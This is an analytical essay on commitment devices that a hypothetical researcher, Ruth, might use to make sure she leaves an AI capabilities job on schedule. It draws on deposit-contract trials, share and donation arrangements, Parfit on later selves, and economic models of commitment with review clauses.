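Ruth could make staying cost money too. Suppose she loses a sum *F* next month unless she leaves today. Because the loss is in the future, it feels to her like β*F*. Waiting a month saves her (1 − β)*c*, as before, but now costs her β*b* + β*F*. If she otherwise expects to leave next month, she leaves today when

*F* > (1 − β)*c*/β − *b*.

With the earlier values (*c* = 10, *b* = 2, β = 0.7), the right side is 4.3 − 2, or about 2.3 units. To turn this into money, suppose Ruth would pay $100,000 to avoid the job search and the other unpleasantness of leaving. Each unit is then worth $10,000, and the forfeit has to be more than about $23,000. Her $20,000 isn't quite enough, so she would stay in the job and lose the money.

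She could easily make this mistake by underestimating her present bias. If she expects her β to be 0.75, she will calculate that $13,300 is enough. Adding 50% to be safe brings her to $20,000, which is still too little.

A single forfeit also stops working once she has paid it, because in February 2030 she would face the same choice with no more money at stake. If she can afford to risk $60,000, she would do better to split it into two forfeits of $30,000, one due at the start of January and the other at the start of February, since each is large enough to make her leave. The $23,000 figure also assumes that no shares vest in the coming month. In the last week of January, with $200,000 of shares about to vest, $23,000 wouldn't be nearly enough to make her leave.

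All this assumes that *b*, the monthly benefit of leaving, is positive. Suppose the lower pay bothers her so much that leaving would make every month 5 units worse. If she is choosing between leaving now and staying for another five years, the forfeit would have to exceed

*c*/β + 5 × 60 = 314 units,

or about $3.1 million. A modest forfeit can end a delay, but it can't make up for years of lost pay.

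### Trials of deposit contracts

Economists have tested many contracts in which people risk their own money. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, compares how many people accepted them and how many then did what they had planned. These are some of the results:

| Contract | Accepted it | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked away until the saver reaches a goal | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year |
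| Regular deposits, with a penalty for stopping | 27% | 45% |
| Savings lost if a smoker fails a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% |
| Money lost after 14 days without a visit to the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Bets on losing weight | Not applicable (everyone studied had bet) | 20% |

The first trial, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), is often cited as a success because it raised average savings by 81%, but half of the people who opened an account never made another deposit. In the smoking trial, by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), people offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to quit. Two-thirds of those who signed it failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average.

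John ran the second trial in the table with a rural bank in the Philippines. The trial's 913 participants each made a savings plan for an expense such as school fees. A random half could then sign a contract to make regular deposits, and they chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they stopped. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos (about $10), nearly three times as much as an offer simply to lock savings away. But 55% of those who signed broke the contract and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

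More than half of these failures came right after people opened the account. Most people either stopped at once or finished the plan, a pattern that occasional bad luck would be unlikely to produce. John thinks many had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. Participants who seemed most aware of their present bias were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose higher penalties and failed less often. People who are only partly aware of their bias may be the most likely to choose a contract that costs them money and doesn't help.

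*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that people choose these contracts well. The researchers offered contracts to 1,248 people in an experiment on gym attendance. Many accepted, and the contracts significantly increased exercise. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, and they can't have needed both to overcome a lack of self-control. When the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

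Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left participants worse off on average, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise more efficiently. This objection is weaker in Ruth's case. Gym contracts are supposed to benefit the person who signs, but Ruth wants to protect other people and might accept a contract that made her own life somewhat worse.

Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with rewards in an American smoking trial. Some people were offered a reward for quitting. Others were asked to deposit some of their own money, which they would get back with a smaller reward if they quit. Far more people accepted the plain reward, so it helped more people quit overall. But the deposit seemed to work better among people who would have accepted either, and Ruth might be one of them. A funder who wants to move many researchers into safety work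 would probably do better to offer a bonus than a deposit scheme.

These trials involved small sums, and unlike Ruth, most participants had no one paying them to fail. John notes one exception to the generally poor results, a study by Supreet Kaur and colleagues in which the stakes were large and people had chosen modest targets. Ruth can probably learn most from the size of those stakes. She could set a high forfeit and a target she is confident of meeting, such as having applied for three jobs by May 2029.

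### Saving, selling or refusing shares

A cash reserve is the least risky financial preparation. Ruth should measure it in months of spending and recalculate it every year. Savings make it easier to leave, but she could have five years' expenses in the bank and still stay, so a reserve works best alongside a leaving date.

Ruth can also sell each batch of shares as soon as the rules allow. Her wealth would then depend less on the company's success, and she would have less reason to hope that its critics are wrong. Before its listing, Anthropic considered requiring employees to sell on preset schedules that specified the timing, amount and price, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Ruth could ask for a similar plan so that she needn't decide again each time. It would work much like an investor's stop-loss order,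 though it wouldn't cover shares that haven't vested yet.

Refusing shares altogether would remove the vesting dates. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether this is worth doing. In late 2025, one researcher announced a move to Anthropic to help decide what character its models should have, and a critic asked why anyone in such a role would accept shares. The critic thought people who may have to say a model is unsafe should make sure they won't lose a fortune by saying so.

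The researcher agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now. The money could fund donations, make it easier to change careers later, and help the researcher's family. The researcher could always give the shares up later if the conflict began to look worse. Ruth's plan has the same weakness, since it puts off the difficult step until she has more to lose.

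Another Anthropic employee said they had never noticed their shares influencing what they argued for inside the company. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought that friends, status and a stable job were much stronger sources of bias. This is plausible, and it is a reason to guard against those influences as well as the shares.

The one good argument for keeping some shares is that an employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay may be more persuasive if it would cost her money too. That influence matters to someone who wants to change the company from inside, but Ruth plans to leave, so she has less use for it. If the company would pay her somewhat more in cash for taking fewer shares, she should probably accept, because she wouldn't have to wait for a particular date to get the cash.

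### Giving the money away

Ruth could promise to donate much of what she earns, so that she has less to lose by leaving. However, some people worried about AI risk argue that donating to causes she cares about could give her another reason to stay. She would want to keep earning so that she could keep giving, and might do whatever the company asked in order to keep the job.

Anthropic's donation program shows how strong this incentive can be. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, and that the company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. According to an employee, the match covers up to half of an early employee's shares and up to a quarter of a later employee's.

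Suppose Ruth's company had the same terms and applied them to all her grants. As a newer employee, she could give $50,000 of the $200,000 due in February 2030, and the company would add another $50,000. Waiting until then would produce $250,000 in total, including $100,000 for charity. If she qualified for the better match, she could give $100,000 and the company would add $300,000, for a total of $500,000. Leaving in December would mean forgoing this money, which would be harder the more she cared about the charity.

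A donation pledge may not be binding. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares, but the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. At least one employee has made a legally binding pledge of half their shares. That pledge determines who gets the money but doesn't affect how long the employee stays.

Some people see donations as a way to make up for the harm of capabilities work. One of them guessed that an employee would need to donate about 100% of their salary on average, though with a lot of variation. Critics replied that nobody can put a price on a contribution to a catastrophe, and that paying to offset harm makes it easier to keep causing it. If people joined a company because they think it is good for safety and they are wrong, donating to organizations that share their outlook could repeat the mistake.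 A large donation every year could also make Ruth feel she was already doing her part.

An income ceiling is more promising. Giving What We Can has offered a stricter pledge, under which people choose an amount to live on and give away everything above it. If Ruth sets her ceiling at what the nonprofit would pay her, she won't get used to spending more, and she will have the same amount to live on after she leaves.

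But Ruth would still be tempted to stay for the sake of the charities. One commenter suggested that employees "burn" everything they earn above about $100,000, which they defined as giving it to a random, ineffective charity. This would remove almost all of the temptation, but it would also waste a lot of money that could have paid for safety research, so few people are likely to do it. As a compromise, Ruth could give most of the money to good causes until her leaving date, and promise that everything she earns above the ceiling after that date will go somewhere she doesn't want to support.

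### A stake in somebody else's hands

Ruth should give the money to a friend who can be strict, and tell him in writing to consider only whether she still works for the company. Otherwise, he may be kind and return it in January 2030 after hearing how close she is to leaving. He should have the money before she starts the job, because a promise to pay later is another promise she could break.

The size of the forfeit needed also depends on who receives it. If it goes to a charity she likes, and each dollar the charity receives is worth 60 cents to her, losing the money hurts only 40% as much, so the forfeit has to be more than $57,000 instead of $23,000. A smaller sum would work if it went to a cause she dislikes, but the money might do some harm. The best choice is probably a harmless organization she has no interest in.

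A sum that frightens Ruth as a doctoral student may seem trivial after three years at a frontier company. To make the stake grow with her pay, she could hand over a tenth of each batch of shares, or the cash from selling that tenth, as soon as she is allowed to. On the schedule above, this would come to about $160,000 before tax by the end of 2029. She would get it all back on the day she left. She should have a lawyer check the arrangement, since companies often restrict what employees can do with their shares.

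The money at stake could also come from someone else. At New York University's law school, the economist Erica Field studied a lottery that assigned one of two kinds of financial aid to students considering public-interest law, which pays much less than corporate work. Some students borrowed money for tuition, and the school would repay the loans if they took a public-interest job. For others, the school paid the tuition upfront, and they would have to repay it if they didn't take such a job.

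The two packages were worth about the same, and under either one a graduate who chose corporate work ended up in debt. Yet students whose tuition the school had paid at the start were more likely to go into public-interest law. Field attributes this to people's dislike of being in debt, even when they can expect somebody else to pay it off.

The result suggests that a funder would do better to pay for the end of Ruth's doctorate on similar terms, as in a return-of-service scheme, than to promise her the same sum when she moves. But the law students were choosing their first jobs after graduating and had never earned a corporate lawyer's salary.

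## Binding a later self who may know more

Suppose Ruth's devices work, and she leaves her job on 31 December 2029 because she would otherwise lose $30,000 and two friends are waiting to hear that she has gone. But suppose she has also learned by then that her method for making training runs cheaper lets the company retrain a faulty model in days instead of months, and that its safety researchers now rely on her team to remove the dangerous behavior they find. Nobody could have told her this in 2026. If staying has become the right decision, her devices will have pushed her into a mistake.

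In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Schelling describes people as wanting to bind themselves when their preferences at the time of acting differ from their earlier ones, and they would have chosen differently if they could have made a final decision earlier. This is true of someone who gives in to a craving, but also of someone who has learned something, so it doesn't settle which self should decide.

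### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

The classic example of self-binding is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, the crew follows his original order and keeps rowing.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is fairly easy in the story, because the sorceress Circe has warned Ulysses what the Sirens' song does to everyone who hears it, and he will want to go home again once he is out of earshot. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim behind such cases, that people bind themselves while calm to prevent a decision in the heat of the moment.

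Ruth may be calm when she makes both decisions. In December 2029 she will be calm and have three more years of experience. If emotion drives either decision, it could be the first, which she might make just after reading something frightening. There is also no clear point at which her temptation to abandon the plan will end, so she may never come to thank her friends for holding her to it.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a case closer to her situation. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that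 if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. If you promise never to give a friend cigarettes, you can still refuse when he begs, but only because addiction clouds his judgment. Ulysses's crew can refuse to untie him for a similar reason, since the Sirens' song has enchanted him. The nobleman is neither addicted nor enchanted. His wife might take his change of mind as proof that he can no longer judge well. Otherwise, she can refuse to release herself from the promise at his request only if she sees the young man she married as a different self, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this view understandable because he thinks being the same person over time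 depends on connections, such as memory, character and intention, that can weaken.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) uses this reasoning against Parfit, who also accepts that people can't bind others by their promises. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man had no right to give away the middle-aged man's inheritance. Beck adds that the middle-aged man has lost his socialism but still has some of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some of his right to release his wife from her promise. Twenty years will have changed her too, which on Parfit's view weakens that promise.

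Elster raises a similar doubt about political constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly self-binding. Ruth's device could also come close to binding someone else if she changes enough by 2029.

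So neither the earlier nor the later Ruth has authority just because of when she came. But the nobleman's choice also affects the peasants, who need land whichever self he identifies with, and Ruth's plan likewise concerns other people's safety. Her friends therefore need to decide which Ruth is more likely to be right about the risk and about her job, not which is the real one. The later Ruth knows more, but she also has more to gain from concluding that she should stay.

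How much weight her later opinion deserves depends partly on how likely she is to hold it even if it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2026 she thinks staying past 2029 is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, there is a 90% chance that she will think so by then. If it is wrong, there is still a 60% chance that she will think it right, because of her salary, her friends and her colleagues' arguments. Her later conviction would then raise the probability that staying is right from 50% to only 60%. If the chance of being wrongly convinced were 10%, her conviction would raise it to 90%.

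### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied how to protect someone from temptation without stopping her from using what she learns. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a saver who is tempted to spend too much but will also find out later how much she needs to spend. She should keep all her options if she faces no temptation, and commit to a single plan if she has nothing to learn. If other people could check what she had learned, she could sign a contract that depended on it. The problem is harder when only she knows, because others can't tell a real need from a craving.

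The best rule in their model always sets a minimum amount that she must save. Under a certain condition on how likely different levels of need are, this is the only rule necessary, and she should be free to save more. At the highest levels of need, a tempted saver would spend more than her earlier self would approve of in any circumstances, so letting her save less than the minimum does no good. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

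In the simplest version, the saver has either an ordinary need or a greater one. With a β of 0.7, she wants to spend as much on an ordinary need as an unbiased person would on a need 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as great. If the greater need is less than 1.43 times the ordinary one, the best rule makes her save the same amount in both cases. Above that threshold, the rule should let her spend more when her need is greater.

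This suggests that an exception is worth having only if Ruth's reason for it is large compared with her temptation to stay. It wouldn't be enough that her project would go slightly better if she stayed, but it might be enough if the safety researchers really couldn't retrain a dangerous model without her.

If we treat years of safety work as savings, the minimum amount saved becomes a latest leaving date, and the freedom to save more becomes freedom to leave earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because a saver can put aside a little less, whereas Ruth either leaves or stays. The model also assumes that nobody can check the saver's reasons, but Ruth's advisers can check some of hers.

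### A duty to stop and review

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds outside checks to this kind of model. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. People can do as they like up to the limit, and those who want to go well beyond it must ask for an audit, which lets them do whatever the facts justify. Auditing everyone is never best, even when audits are very cheap. When audits are more expensive, auditing only the middle cases can be better. But the rule-maker may then have to enforce decisions that look wasteful afterwards, which Ruth's friends would probably be reluctant to do.

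Under such a rule, Ruth could leave at any time up to 31 December 2029 without anyone's approval, but would have to convince her advisers if she wanted to stay longer. An audit would take the advisers a few evenings. The rule would also discourage weak excuses, because she would gain nothing by requesting a review she expected to fail.

Governments have had to decide what should count as an exception. Halac and Yared write that Germany could once exceed its budget limit because of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has been able to do so only in a natural disaster or another unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both the exception and a plan to repay the extra borrowing. Ruth's written exceptions could follow the same pattern. A promotion wouldn't qualify, since she would have accepted it herself, but the sudden loss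 of the only other person who can retrain a dangerous model might.

The review she has planned for March 2029 can serve as the audit. She should take leave for it, perhaps two weeks, so that she can think about the decision away from her team. If by the end her advisers disagree with each other, can't get enough information, or aren't persuaded that she should stay longer, the December date stands and she starts applying for jobs. Any extension they approve should last no more than six months, and she would need a new reason for another. When an exit condition leads to a review, she should stop the work in question immediately and resume it only if the outcome is in her favor.

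The friend holding her money needs matching instructions. He should still check only whether she works for the company on a given date, but her advisers could move that date by writing to him before it arrives. Otherwise she would lose the money for staying with their approval.

The economists' results are about ideal rules for people who respond to incentives as the models assume. They don't show that a review would work as well for someone whose advisers are her friends and can't see all the evidence.

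### Telling learning from drift

In the review, Ruth's advisers have to decide whether she has learned something or her values have drifted. One test is whether the Ruth of 2026 would have accepted her argument for staying. She can make this easier to judge by writing down, before she starts the job, what would persuade her to stay and which arguments she has already rejected. She could have predicted in 2026 that another year would make her more useful, so that shouldn't count as a discovery. How the safety researchers came to use her method could count, because she couldn't have known that in advance.

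The weakness of this test is that the earlier Ruth knew less. A doctoral student might reject a sound argument because she has never seen a large model fail. So if an argument fails the test, Ruth's advisers should examine it more closely rather than automatically reject it.

Another test is whether outsiders with the same facts agree with her. Former colleagues who have left the company are especially useful to ask, because they saw much of the same evidence but no longer depend on the company for a salary. In the earlier example, once Ruth was convinced, the probability that staying was right was 60%. Suppose outsiders would agree with her 80% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong. Their agreement would raise the probability to about 86%, and their disagreement would lower it to about 27%. The probability would change much less if the outsiders had all got their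 opinions from the same group of friends.

Her advisers could ask some other questions too:

| Question | A sign of learning | A sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| What changed her mind? | She can name a fact or an argument | She feels calmer but can't say why |
| How have her other views changed? | Some changes are inconvenient for her | Every change makes it easier to stay |
| Would she stay if the two jobs swapped salaries? | Yes, for the same reasons | The case for staying suddenly looks weaker |
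| Can she still make the case for leaving? | Her friends in safety research recognize it as theirs | She describes a view that nobody holds |
| When did she change her mind? | Before she had much to gain from it | Soon after a promotion or a large grant of shares |

Nobody seems to have tested whether these questions distinguish learning from drift. An intelligent person who wants to stay could probably prepare good answers to most of them. She would find it harder to change what she wrote in 2026 or to control what her former colleagues say.

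### Carlsmith's refusal to commit in advance

Joe Carlsmith has explained why he didn't want to commit himself against changing his mind. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He thinks that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

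In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts that a company can distort its employees' views, because it may be an echo chamber and people easily absorb the beliefs around them. But he doesn't want to commit now to "learning nothing" that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. He doesn't believe he has strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

As precautions, he plans to stay in contact with people who hold varied views about AI, and to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. If he can't do roughly as much public writing as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to simply admit it and leave.

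He also published many of his main views before he joined. In his essay he adds that he is much more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own, and that he might push harder for regulation. Anyone can compare these statements with what he thinks in a few years. If he has moved toward his colleagues' views, readers can ask what persuaded him.

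One commenter thought the essay made a complete case against working at Anthropic and that Carlsmith was straining to justify working there anyway. Another replied that Carlsmith just disagreed with the critic about how strong the arguments were. Readers can't easily tell from the essay which commenter is right, because someone who was rationalizing could list the same objections and sincerely find the replies stronger.

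Ruth has less reason to trust her future self than Carlsmith has to trust his. She made her plan because she expected the job to give her bad reasons to stay. He also wasn't taking a capabilities job that he planned to leave by a certain date, so a mistaken exit would probably do more harm in his case. But he is right that it would be foolish to promise never to learn from one's colleagues, especially for Ruth, who is taking the job to learn. She can let her beliefs change and still promise not to stay past her leaving date unless somebody else finds her reasons convincing.

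### Whether exits help

By 2029, Ruth may think that the company would be more dangerous without her. People have argued about this for years. *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged employees to quit immediately. One commenter replied that their replacements would care far less about the risk, an argument also made in the debate over Gao's pledge. This commenter, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 50%, thought worried employees should stay until many of them could press for a pause together. The response was that the time for a pause had already come.

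The replacement argument is stronger if many people leave. The most worried employees would presumably go first, and those who remained might disclose less and resist regulation more. One defender of staying guessed that if only some of the worried researchers quit, AI progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of the risk would fall by 10%. People who favor quitting would expect a larger slowdown or a smaller loss of awareness.

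People who favor leaving point out that former employees can still try to influence the company by speaking out, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Insiders don't always have much power. Even OpenAI's board failed when it tried to remove the chief executive. An employee who stays in order to raise the alarm may not be senior enough to see the evidence, and may get only one chance to use it. Still, a single well-timed disclosure from inside could outweigh the harm of several people staying too long.

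Much depends on how far a company still listens to its own staff and, for Ruth, on how much difference one person makes. Suppose 200 of her company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about AI risk, and only 5% of new recruits are. If 50 of the worried researchers leave and the company replaces them, the worried share falls from 20% to about 15%. If only Ruth leaves, it falls to about 19.9%.

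She may have joined partly because, as Expert 8 argued, one more engineer does little to speed up AI. If so, she can't easily claim later that one more worried engineer makes the company much safer. She might turn out to have unusual influence, but engineers whom managers listen to about safety probably also get a lot of capabilities work done.

The replacement argument also does badly on the test of what she knew in 2026, because people were already making it then. It counts as something she has learned only if she has new evidence for it, such as a training run that managers delayed because she objected. Her advisers can ask for one example, and if she has none after three years, she probably shouldn't expect to achieve much by staying a fourth.

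Most of the value of her plan comes from her later safety work, so it doesn't depend on her departure changing the company. If she also wants to influence the company by leaving, she will have to say publicly why she left.

### Devices as excuses

A commitment device could do harm by making Ruth feel better about taking the job. Without one, she might admit that she probably wouldn't leave, and so turn the offer down. With a leaving date, two advisers and some money at stake, she can tell herself that she has dealt with the problem.

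With the invented values from the start (15 units of later good, 3 of harm from the planned years, and 10 of harm if she never leaves), the plan is worth −1.2 units if she has a 40% chance of leaving. A device that raises that chance to 60% makes the plan worth 3.2 units, a gain of 4.4 for someone who would have taken the job anyway. But if someone takes the job because of the device and would otherwise have gone straight into safety work worth 8 units, the result is 4.8 units worse. If everyone who uses the device belongs to one of these two groups, it does good overall only if more than about 52% of them would have taken the job without it.

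Nobody knows the real share, but Ruth can find out which group she belongs to by writing down, before she designs any device, what she would do if none existed. If she would go straight into safety work, she should take the capabilities job only if the device makes that job the better choice. She should also be cautious about how much a device will help, since many of the politicians and savers who made such commitments broke them.

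Many researchers will take capabilities jobs whether or not anyone offers these devices, and some of them will want help with leaving, which is a reason to keep offering and recommending them. Advisers could offer the devices only to people who have already accepted a job, since they can no longer use them as a reason to accept it. But that would help fewer people, because the best time to hand over money or recruit a strict friend is before starting.

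### Whether someone who needs a device should take the job

A simpler objection is that if Ruth doubts she will leave, she shouldn't join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out a standard philosophical example of this problem. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The professor could do the review, but if she agrees to do it, she won't. If she agreed and did it, the student would get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, somebody else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never does it, the student will get no offer.

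Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while actualists think she should decline, because of what she would actually do if she agreed. Possibilism would let Ruth take the job simply because she is able to leave it later. That is far too lenient as practical advice, since nearly everyone who stays too long could have left.

The objection has more force under actualism, but there is a reply, because a device can change what someone would actually do. If Procrastinate gives a colleague $500 to keep unless she sends her comments by Friday, she may well send them, and if she would, she ought to agree to write them. Similarly, Ruth may need a device and still be right to take the job, depending on how likely she is to leave once she has it. A 60% chance would be above the 45% she needs if her alternative is a harmless job elsewhere, but below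 the 82% she needs if she could go straight into safety work.

The higher figure is probably right for many people with Ruth's offer. One critic of working at frontier companies argues that these companies now hire so selectively that anyone they would hire for machine-learning research is probably good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. If that is true of Ruth, her commitment device would have to be unusually effective to justify taking the job.

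Companies or advisers who used the objection as a rule would also exclude the wrong people. Someone who says she needs no device may be more reliable than Ruth, or may just be naive about her own procrastination. Ruth at least knows that she might not leave. But if she would accept the offer only with the strictest device she can think of, she must believe that she would probably stay without it. Since people often break even strict commitments, she should then turn the offer down.
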